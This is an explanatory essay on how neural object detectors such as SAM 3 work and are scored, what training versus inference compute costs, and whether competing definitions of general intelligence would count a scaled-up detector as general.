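# From object detector to general intelligence: whether scaling up is enough, and what narrow models reveal about the cost

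## How a neural network detects objects in video

Object detection means locating the things in an image or video frame and identifying each one. Given a frame of a living room, a detector might return the corners of a rectangle labeled "cat", with a confidence of 0.93, and those of another labeled "sofa", with a confidence of 0.88. Wildlife researchers, car makers and video editors use detectors, nearly all of which are now neural networks. Whether a much larger network of the same kind would learn to do many jobs instead of only this one depends on what the network computes, what its builders train it to do and how much arithmetic it takes to train and run.

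A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. For a picture, the input is the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results, and sets some of the sums to zero. It repeats this through many layers until the last layer gives the output. The parameters start out random. To train the network, engineers first choose a training objective, a quantity to make as small (or as large) as possible, such as the error between the network's boxes and the correct ones. A program then repeatedly changes all the parameters a little in whichever direction lowers the error, so nobody has to write a rule for what a cat looks like.

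Labelled data are images to which a person, or increasingly another program, has attached the correct answer, such as a box around a cat and the word "cat". Unlabelled data are images without those answers. Unlabelled images are almost free to collect from the internet, but labelling them takes work.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP performed per second. A network's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, which excludes the FLOP the finished network uses on each new image.

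### One frame through a detector

A colour frame of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels contains about three million numbers. A typical recent detector cuts it into 5,184 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers, called its features. In the early layers, these features reflect little more than edges and colours. Later layers mix in information from other squares, so the features for a patch of fur also depend on the ear above it and the whiskers beside it. Engineers call this part of the network the backbone.

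The next part of the network produces candidate boxes. In one common design, DETR, the network has a fixed number of slots, perhaps 200, and each slot gathers features from across the frame and outputs one box. Many older detectors instead start from thousands of preset rectangles and adjust them. Every candidate also gets class scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1 for "cat", "sofa" and so on. If a frame contains three objects, most of the 200 candidates should have scores near zero.

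During training, the frame comes with labelled boxes, and the training program compares the candidate boxes with them. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Suppose the labelled box is 100 by 100 pixels and the candidate is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the score is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. An error of a fifth of the box's width has lowered the score by a third.

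The program pairs each labelled object with one candidate to minimize the total mismatch over the frame, then adds up the errors. The total rises when a paired candidate's box is off target or its score for the correct class is low, and when an unpaired candidate predicts an object. With one common penalty, a score of 0.3 for "cat" on a real cat adds −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, while a score of 0.35 would add about 1.05.

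The correction comes next. An algorithm known as backpropagation works back from the total error L through the layers and computes a slope, ∂L/∂w, for every parameter w: how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Each parameter then moves a small step against its slope,

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the length of the step. A single step changes very little, so training repeats the cycle over an enormous number of images. Afterwards the parameters normally stay fixed, and the detector runs on new frames without any labels.

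Researchers mostly compare finished detectors by average precision, or AP. They sort a detector's reported boxes from most to least confident and count a box as right if it overlaps a labelled object of the same class by more than some threshold. A box with an overlap of 0.67 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and AP is the average precision over the levels of recall. Say a test set has three cats and the detector's first, third and fourth boxes are right. Precision at those points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the simplest form of AP is their mean, 0.81. Researchers usually report AP averaged over classes and several thresholds, then multiplied by 100.

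### From frames to video

A detector of this kind treats every frame as a separate picture. It may find two cats in one frame and two in the next without matching them up, so a tracker does the matching. The simplest trackers reuse the overlap score. At 30 frames per second, a cat seldom moves far between frames. If its box shifts by 20 pixels, the new box still overlaps the old one with a score of 0.67, while the box of the other cat across the room scores 0. The tracker therefore gives the new box the same number as the old one. This method fails when the cat walks behind the sofa or the two cats cross, so better trackers also store features of each object's appearance.

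SAM 3 (Segment Anything Model 3) detects objects and tracks them through video. Meta released the model and its parameters publicly in November 2025 (*New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects*, 2025). SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", or a box around an example, and returns every matching object, whereas most earlier detectors were limited to a fixed list of categories. It gives each object a box and a mask, which is the set of pixels the object fills. In video, it also gives each object an identity that should persist from frame to frame.

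*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of about 850 million parameters. About 450 million encode the image, 300 million encode the text, and only 100 million make up the detector and tracker. Before training the network to detect objects, Carion and colleagues trained the two encoders on 5.4 billion pairs of images and texts, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" would produce similar features. The detector and tracker share the image encoder but are otherwise separate, because the detector needs features that are alike for all cats, while the tracker needs features that tell one cat from another. The team therefore trained the detector first, then froze the image encoder and trained the tracker on top of it.

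On each new frame, the tracker carries the existing masks forward, using a memory of how each object looked in earlier frames, while the detector searches the frame from scratch. A matching step compares the tracker's masks with the detector's by overlap, and a detection that matches no existing mask starts a new track. To filter out false detections, SAM 3 delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, and drops a new track unless detections support it in at least half of those frames. It also periodically replaces the tracker's mask with a confident new one from the detector, so that small errors do not accumulate in the memory.

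The presence head, a small addition to the detector, deals with objects that are absent. Whether a frame contains a cat at all depends on the whole picture, while the exact position of a box is a local matter, and the 200 candidates had to handle both. SAM 3 splits the probability in two:

p(candidate matches the phrase) = p(it matches, given that the object is in the frame) × p(the object is in the frame).

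Suppose the prompt is "cat" and the frame shows only a dog. A candidate detection on the dog might score 0.8 because the dog is the most cat-like thing in the frame. But if the presence score is 0.05, multiplying the two scores gives 0.04, and SAM 3 returns no detections.

Most of the effort went into labelling data. A person working unaided took about 38 minutes on average to outline every object that matched one phrase in one short video. Carion and colleagues built a loop in which SAM 3 proposed masks, language models they had trained to check masks accepted or rejected them, and people corrected what remained. For still images, this cut the average time per image and phrase from 90 seconds to 23. The resulting dataset has 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. A further synthetic set, which no person checked, has 1.4 billion masks.

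Carion and colleagues don't use AP as their main measure because it doesn't measure whether a confidence of 0.9 means anything in practice. They count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 and multiply two scores, one for the quality of the masks when the object is present and one for judging whether it is present. The product, called cgF1, has a maximum of 100. This table compares their main results with those of the strongest earlier systems. Their results are all "zero-shot", meaning the model was tested before any training on the test collection in question.

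| Test | SAM 3 | Earlier system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Co/Gold, masks (cgF1) | 54.1 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 72.8 |
| LVIS, masks (AP) | 48.5 | 38.5 (DINO-X) | – |
| COCO, boxes (AP) | 56.4 | 56.0 (DINO-X) | – |
| RF100-VL, boxes (AP) | 15.2 | 15.7 (Grounding DINO) | – |

The doubling in the first row is the paper's headline result, but it deserves some caution because SA-Co is Meta's own benchmark and was produced by the same process as the training data. On COCO, an older test with a short list of everyday categories, the gain is under half a point. On RF100-VL, a set of specialised image collections, SAM 3 did slightly worse than an older detector until it received ten labelled examples per category, which raised its score to 36.5. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that the model struggles with aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images.

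Experiments with a lighter version of the model also suggest where the improvement came from. Trained only on existing public data, that version scored 23.7 on SA-Co/Gold, about as well as the best earlier system. Adding 1 percent of the hand-checked collection raised the score to 34.0, and adding all of it raised the score to 45.5, so the other 99 percent added about as much as the first 1 percent. The presence head added 1.5 points. Training on "hard negatives", phrases for absent things that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly outlined, added almost 15, although that figure comes from a separate set of training runs.

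On video, SAM 3 achieved 82 to 89 percent of the human tracking score, depending on the source of the clips. It processes a still image with more than 100 objects in 30 milliseconds on one high-end chip, but each tracked object adds computation, and the original version could track only about five at once in near real time. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), a March update, handles up to 16 objects in a single pass and doubles the speed from 16 to 32 frames per second on videos with a moderate number of objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that searching for more kinds of object also takes more computation, since every phrase is a separate query.

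It is not quite settled whether a newer system has overtaken SAM 3. The nearest rival may be the system in *Falcon Perception* (2026). The paper reports a mask quality of 62.1 on SA-Co, close to SAM 3's 65.9, but only 0.64 against SAM 3's 0.82 for telling whether the object is present. Multiplying the newer system's two scores gives a cgF1 of about 40. In the paper's example pictures, its masks are cleaner than SAM 3's when the prompt involves written text, positions or relations between objects, so SAM 3 may already have lost its lead on complicated prompts. Other work from 2026 builds on SAM 3, including a tracker in *Towards Automatic Video Annotation with ASH* (2026) that scored 68.1 on one benchmark, where the best earlier result was 66.0.

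*Perception Test 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants had to track the objects that answered a question about a video. The winners used Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general model from Google, to identify those objects and SAM 3 to follow them. They scored 0.664, against 0.497 for the best entry of earlier years. The runners-up had another general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, draw the complete box tracks itself, then refined the boxes in further passes, including one with the older SAM 2.1.

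### The 2012 experiment and its cat unit

Thirteen years before SAM 3, a team from Google and Stanford trained a somewhat larger network, with 1 billion parameters, without using labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained it on 10 million still images of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video, so the data contained no motion and nothing to track. The network was never given the task of finding cats in videos, although people often remember it as having learned to do that.

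The network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into features and then rebuilds the image from them. For each layer, with x as the input, the training objective was to make the following quantity small, summed over the images:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ · Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²).

The parameters W₁ turn the input into features and W₂ turn the features back, so the first term is the difference between the rebuilt input and the original. In the second term, H pools neighbouring features into groups, and the sum is small when only a few groups are active for any one image. This pushes similar features into the same group, so the group keeps responding when its pattern shifts or deforms a little. Neither term is specific to cats or any other object. The weight λ was 0.1, and ε is a small constant.

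Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A later replication used far less hardware. Other large networks of the time had around 10 million parameters. Le and colleagues noted that their network still had a million times fewer neurons and synapses than the human visual cortex.

The search for cats began only after training, and it did need labels. The researchers ran 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 pictures of other things through the finished network and recorded the output of every unit (a unit is a part of the network that computes a single number). For each unit, they tried 20 cut-off values between its lowest and highest output, counted any picture with an output above the cut-off as a cat, and kept the cut-off with the best accuracy. They then picked the most accurate unit, which was right on 74.8 percent of the pictures (one table in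 the paper has 74.6). Answering "no" every time would have been right on 64.8 percent, the share of pictures without a cat. The best unit for human faces was right on 81.7 percent, compared with the same 64.8 percent for always answering "no".

The unit's accuracy was ten points higher than always answering "no" would give, which is a real signal but makes it a weak detector. The figure is probably a little too high, because Le and colleagues chose the unit and its cut-off on the same pictures they used to measure it. The best unit in the same network before any training got 66.0 percent, so training did produce the response to cats. For faces, they also removed every training image in which a standard program found a face and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.5 percent, so its response to faces came from what was common on YouTube. Each unit gave one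 number for a whole picture, with no box around the object, so by the usual definition it did not detect objects.

To test whether the features were useful for another task, Le and colleagues added a layer of classifiers and trained the whole network to sort labelled pictures from the ImageNet collection into about 22,000 categories. It was right 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier result. Without the training on unlabelled images, the same network got 13.6 percent, so about a third of the improvement came from the unlabelled images and the rest from the network itself and its labelled training.

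### The cost of training and the cost of use

Producing the parameters took three days on 1,000 machines. Running one picture through the finished network takes a tiny fraction of that computation, and this gap is typical. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives rough figures for ResNet-152, a well-known network that names what an image shows without locating it. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP and classifying one image takes about 10¹⁰, a ratio of a billion to one. He credits the numbers to a 2018 analysis by Hernandez and Amodei, and notes that the computation needed to train vision networks has been falling.

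The ratio is so large because training runs the network many times, correcting it after each batch of images. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith priced at about $10,000 in 2020, would take about 28 hours to train the network and a ten-thousandth of a second to process a single image. Both times are lower limits, since real programs rarely use a chip's full speed.

Training happens once, but the network runs for as long as anybody wants its output. Running ResNet-152 on video from one camera at 30 frames per second takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which adds up to as much computation as the training used after a little over a year. With a thousand such cameras, it takes about nine hours.

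## What makes a system narrow or general

A narrow system, such as a cat detector, can do one task or one kind of task. A general system can do many unlike tasks, including ones it wasn't trained on. These descriptions are enough to classify the easy cases, but not some ordinary systems. SAM 3, for example, finds whatever a noun phrase names, so whether it has one task or four million depends on whether finding a cat and finding a teapot count as the same task. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, but these classify some systems differently, both real and imaginary.

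### Counting tasks

The most obvious measure of generality is the number of tasks a system can do. By that measure, DeepMind's Gato is very general. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained this single network, with the same parameters for every task, on 604 distinct tasks with different inputs and available actions. They converted the data from all the tasks into one flat sequence of tokens, or small numbered units, and used it to train a transformer, the design behind large language models.

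The number of tasks a system can do depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Fifty levels of a video game might be fifty tasks or one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore sorts agents into five levels of generality, which, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), reflect the diversity of the tasks as well as their number. That helps, but builders can still raise the count by training on one more task, so a high count may reveal more about the training data than about how the network would handle a task it wasn't trained on.

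### Tasks missing from the training

Many researchers care about whether a system can do tasks it wasn't trained on. François Chollet, then at Google, traced the idea to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and had not been prepared for. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets a similar goal for agents, which should apply what they know about objects and physics to unfamiliar environments.

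*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks generalization by how much novelty a system can handle. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, as when a network tells cats from dogs in pictures it hasn't seen. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the builders did not foresee. A robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has this ability. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet thought in 2019 that only people, and possibly some other animals, were capable of it.

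He also wants the test tasks to be new to both the system and its developers. If the developers know the tasks in advance, they can train for them or build in the relevant knowledge, even if the network has never seen those exact examples. Gato's 604 tasks don't meet this condition because its developers chose them, although this doesn't show that Gato would fail on new ones.

### Efficiency in acquiring skills

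A system might still do well on a new task because it had an enormous amount of practice at something close to it. Chollet's own definition allows for this. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, relative to what the system knew at the start, what it experienced and how much adaptation the tasks required. For a required skill level θ on each task T, the formula is

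I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ_C P(C) · GD / (P + E) ].

Here ω is the value somebody places on the task, C is a possible course of training that gets the system to the required skill, and P(C) is the probability of that course. The fraction at the end contains three quantities, all measured using the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- P, the priors, is the share of that program already contained in the system before training.
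- E, the experience, is the relevant information that the training data offer and the system has not yet absorbed, added up step by step. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times has more experience counted against it.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the program still missing for somebody who has both the initial system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples.

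Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.4, so a test of final skill would rank them equal. Both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. The second needs experience of 1.5 and scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.25.

Chollet illustrates difficulty, the least familiar of the three, with two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the next point is −0.1, labelled "true", but a longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. When the shortest rule from training works just as well in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

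Chollet's formula applies to the system that learns, which here is the untrained network and its training algorithm. A detector with fixed parameters is a product of that learning. Chollet calls such a product a skill program and compares it to the ink and paper of a written proof. His definition is therefore awkward to apply to a finished detector, but it explains why buying more labelled data can improve a detector without making it more general.

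*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet, who defines intelligence as learning efficiency, presents this as one useful definition among many. Nobody can compute this efficiency exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every task.

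As a practical substitute, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept private. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, counting and geometry. Leading models have since come close to the maximum on the first version. The ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5 percent for that Anthropic model. In Chollet's formula, however, such a score is only the skill term. How much intelligence it indicates depends on how much practice the model had with similar puzzles during training.

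### Expected reward over all computable environments

Twelve years before Chollet, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without reference to people at all. They collected definitions from experts and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The agent π is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total never exceeds 1. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate.

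Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have equal weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. A specialist with a perfect score in a single 30-bit environment adds about 0.000000001 to its total score. A mediocre learner that earns an extra 0.01 of reward in a 10-bit environment adds about 0.00001, ten thousand times as much.

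Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very crude learner. The learner records which action brought the most reward after each observation. It repeats that action 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it ranks higher because it exploits simple patterns in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue would exploit none.

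The weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of it. There is good reason to be uneasy, because the shortest programs dominate the sum and they describe toy worlds. Describing a kitchen would take an extremely long program, so skill in kitchens adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how high a person would score, because much of the human brain specialises in signals from human senses. They also concede that K cannot be computed exactly and that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of programming language.

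Chollet objects to using an absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, much as a fit human body can cope with mountains and lakes but not with the surface of Venus. He also thinks a test only makes sense for a stated range of tasks, and proposes the range that people can handle. That seems the better choice for deciding whether a detector has become a generally useful system, although it builds human interests into the definition.

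### Levels of performance and human abilities

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) also compares machines with people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), *Levels of AGI* separates performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance.

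A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes narrow systems as doing a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general ones as doing a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Both kinds can be rated on the same performance levels. Level 0 is no AI and level 1 is "emerging". Above those, a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

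Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this scheme for leaving nothing between narrow and general, so they added their five levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the scheme doesn't fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels, and it isn't obvious how to combine a top score in translation with a poor one in geometry.

A battery of separate tests at least makes explicit how abilities are combined into one score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts a standard psychological model of human abilities and gives 10 points each to general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. An AI that scores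 100 points counts as AGI.

Object detection counts for very little in the scoring system that Hendrycks and colleagues use. They divide vision into perception, generating images, visual reasoning and scanning a scene. Perception has five parts, including recognising what an image shows, writing captions and noticing that something in a picture or video is wrong. GPT-4 scored 27 points in total, with none for vision. GPT-5 scored 57, with 4 for vision and none for storing long-term memories.

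The abilities Hendrycks and colleagues chose are open to dispute. They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a version of the psychological model with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts don't cover all of human cognition or compare machines with people robustly enough. Chollet had argued earlier that tests of generality should leave out abilities acquired through experience, such as reading and writing, and test the capacity to acquire them. By that standard, a good part of the 100 points goes to abilities that should not be tested.

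### The definitions applied to six cases

The table runs six cases through the definitions. Few of its entries are measurements. Most follow from working through what each definition would imply.

| Case | Number of tasks | Tasks never trained for | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Reward over all environments | Performance and breadth | Ten human abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for cats only | 1 | None | Low | Very low | Narrow | About 0 |
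| Detector for any noun phrase | 1 or millions | New nouns, but the same operation | Low | Very low | Narrow | A few points at most |
| Chess engine with hand-written rules | 1 | None | Zero | Below a crude learner | Narrow, perhaps superhuman | About 0 |
| Table with an answer to every question | Unlimited | None, since it holds every answer | Zero | High if it covers whole histories | General | High, except for memory |
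| Gato | 604 | A count cannot show this | A count cannot show this | Depends on unfamiliar environments | Depends on its level at each task | Probably low |
| Blind person | Very many | Very many | High | Unknown | General | 90 at most |

The cat detector and SAM 3 are both narrow by almost every measure. Accepting any noun phrase makes SAM 3 more flexible, but its output is always a set of boxes and masks. It can't explain why the cat is on the table or plan how to get it down. It would rank far above the cat detector only if every noun counted as a separate task.

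The definitions disagree most sharply about the table of stored answers, an old thought experiment in which the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person by looking up every reply. Legg and Hutter accept that a giant table that succeeded in a wide range of environments would be highly intelligent by their definition, because they don't care how an agent produces its actions. This conclusion is hard to avoid in their framework, which treats an agent as a rule for choosing the next action from past events. With unlimited paper, anyone could write out such a rule as a table for any fixed length of time.

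However, the entries would have to cover whole histories. A table indexed only by the latest question has no correct entry for "What did I tell you yesterday?". It would also fail in one of Legg and Hutter's simplest environments, which rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. For the same reason, it would lose most of the memory-storage points in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

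Chollet's formula gives a lookup table that holds every answer a score of zero. The initial system already contains the full solution, so the priors are 1 and nothing is left to generalize, which makes the fraction 0 / (1 + E). The two definitions disagree because Legg and Hutter ask whether a system will succeed, while Chollet asks whether its success came from adapting to something new. No real table could answer everything, but real networks do store answers, and larger networks can store more of them. A rise in the number of tasks done is therefore weak evidence of generality unless some of the tasks are new.

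The number of tasks Gato can do is not enough to judge how general it is. Morris and colleagues would need to know how well it does each task compared with people. Chollet would judge it by how quickly it learns tasks that its developers did not choose. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, doing well at hundreds of complicated tasks might add less to its score than noticing very simple patterns elsewhere.

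Blind people cannot do visual detection, but they are clearly generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter explicitly decline to tie intelligence to any particular set of senses, and they treat poor eyesight as something that can bias a test. For Chollet, a fair comparison uses only tasks that everyone being compared could learn, which excludes purely visual tasks when one of them is blind. The battery of ten abilities makes no such adjustment, so a blind person loses the 10 points for vision and some of the points for visual memory. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the battery for machines, so this lower score is not a judgment about people. But it does mean that general intelligence can't require a full score, even if a full score would be good evidence of it. General intelligence also doesn't require visual detection, which is all a cat detector does.

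### Accuracy, size and the ability to act alone

A system can be highly accurate without being general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* lists AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of virtuoso narrow AI under Morris and colleagues' scheme, and places the general systems of about 2024 no higher than "emerging". A system can be much broader than AlphaGo and still be worse than an average adult at most of what it does. None of GPT-4's 27 points came from vision, where even a modest object detector does something useful.

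None of the definitions includes the number of parameters. SAM 3 is somewhat smaller than the 2012 network with the cat unit, but it handles far more. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. They regard efficient use of computation as an important goal but not as part of intelligence. Chollet likewise leaves computation out of his main formula, though he suggests that others could add it. Size may well help to produce generality, but that causal claim needs separate evidence.

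A system's autonomy is also separate from its generality. A detector for one particular cat can operate a cat flap all year without anyone's approval and still be just as narrow. A language model may have a far wider range of abilities, yet do nothing until someone types a question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately for this reason, as a matter of how people and the system work together. Legg and Hutter write about agents that act, but in their framework just printing an answer can count as an action.

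### What a detector misses in a photograph

In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) used a photograph of President Obama to argue that computers were very far from understanding images. The White House photographer Pete Souza took it in a locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010. An aide, Marvin Nicholson, is weighing himself, and Obama has put a toe on the scale. Karpathy asked what a computer would have to know to make sense of the picture.

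A detector could return boxes labelled "person", "mirror", "shoe" and "scale", all of them correct, without getting anywhere near the joke. Karpathy began his own list with the setting, which he took to be a hallway, and with the three mirrors, which mean that some of the people in the picture are only reflections. A viewer also has to recognise Obama from very few pixels. The rest of the joke takes knowledge of several other kinds:

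- A scale measures the force on it, so the toe raises the reading.
- Nicholson is trying to find out his weight, and the trick works only if he doesn't notice the toe.
- He will see a number that is too high and may believe it.
- Many people would be unhappy to weigh more than they expected.
- Presidents do not usually play this sort of trick, which makes it funnier.

This involves physics, other people's beliefs and feelings, a prediction about the next few seconds, and some idea of how presidents behave. Hardly any of it is in the pixels, so a detector that drew more accurate boxes would still lack it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, most of it belongs under general knowledge and reasoning, which includes attributing mental states to others.

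The photograph is now a poor test of the latest models. When Eversberg (2024) returned to it twelve years later in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, explanations of the joke had been on the web for so long that a model might have learned one. A fair test would need new photographs with new jokes.

On broader measures, GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning, but only 4 for vision. GPT-4 had scored 8 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning. These scores give some indication that by 2025 the knowledge behind the joke was less of an obstacle than seeing exactly what was going on, although the vision score also covers generating images. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, including the one that the winners of the Perception Test competition used to pick out the relevant objects.

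## Whether a larger detector becomes a more general one

SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters and the 2012 network had a billion. Some language models are hundreds of times larger, so engineers could presumably build a detector of that size too. There is a fairly simple argument that it would turn out to be general:

1. Scaling up a network, which means using more parameters, data and training compute while the training objective stays the same, lowers its error.
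2. A lower error at recognising things requires more knowledge of the world.
3. A network with enough knowledge of the world is generally capable.

Scaling up is enough for generality, without changing what the network is trained to do, if larger detectors make fewer errors, making fewer errors requires more knowledge, and that knowledge leads to broader capability. There is good evidence that error falls with scale. It is much less clear how much knowledge this reduction requires, and the step from knowledge to capability fails for a network that can only output boxes and class names.

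### How error falls with size

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google trained image classifiers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. A classifier names what an image shows without locating it. Theirs were Vision Transformers (ViTs), which take in squares of an image as a language model takes in pieces of text. In one test, they froze a trained network's parameters and added one simple layer, fitted to ten labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In another, they continued training the whole network on all of ImageNet.

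The best error that a given amount of training compute could buy followed a formula:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c.

E is the share of test pictures the network gets wrong and C is the training compute. The other four letters are constants that Zhai and colleagues fitted to their results:

- b sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows.
- a sets the overall size of the part of the error that compute can remove.
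- c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute.
- d keeps the error finite when there is almost no compute. Even a program that always guesses the most common class is sometimes right.

Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent b is 0.3, the floor c is 10 percent, and a network trained with a lot of compute has an error of 20 percent. Ten times the compute halves the part of the error above the floor, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, so the error falls to 15 percent. A hundred times the compute brings it to 12.5 percent, and a thousand times to about 11.3 percent. Each tenfold increase requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before and reduces the error by half as much.

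The measured results have a similar pattern. This table gives the accuracy of six of the networks with ten labelled pictures per class. All six were trained on the 3 billion images for a similar number of steps.

| Parameters (millions) | FLOP per image (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 2.5 | 52.1 |
| 22 | 9.2 | 67.6 |
| 86 | 35 | 76.8 |
| 303 | 123 | 81.5 |
| 1,011 | 533 | 84.5 |
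| 1,843 | 965 | 84.9 |

When Zhai and colleagues continued training the largest network on all of ImageNet, it reached 90.45 percent accuracy, a record at the time. With one labelled picture per class, it reached 69.52 percent. Network size and the amount of data had to grow together. More images did not help the smallest networks, but a network with 303 million parameters, whose error stopped falling at 27 percent on 30 million images, reached 19 percent on larger collections.

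The gains also showed signs of running out. The largest networks fell short of the straight-line trend that smaller ones had followed on a logarithmic plot. On a version of ImageNet with reassessed labels, the 1.8-billion-parameter network scored 90.81 percent, compared with 90.72 for an earlier, smaller one. On a test of bird species, it did slightly worse than the network about half its size. Zhai and colleagues warn that their formula may not hold for larger networks than they tried or for other designs, and it did not fit every test well.

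All of these networks are classifiers. *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) enlarged a detector's backbone about 15 times, from 197 million parameters to 3 billion, and the detector's box AP on COCO rose 2.3 points, from 60.8 to 63.1. Size may not account for all of that gain. The larger network was trained on 70 million images, compared with 14 million for the smaller one. It also had a round of training without labels, and was then trained on a second set of labelled boxes before COCO. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to match the training data in their comparisons. Still, a larger detector detects better, and I would expect that to hold for somewhat larger ones.

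### How much the labels can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what labels can add. A label that picks one class out of 1,000 carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, the same as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The standard ImageNet training set has 1.28 million labelled images, so its labels carry at most

1.28 million × 9.97 ≈ 12.8 million bits,

or 1.6 megabytes, which is less than many phone photographs take up. This ceiling has a concrete meaning. Anyone who already had the images and the training program, including its random starting values, could rebuild the trained network exactly from a file of 1.6 megabytes, because the labels are the only thing missing.

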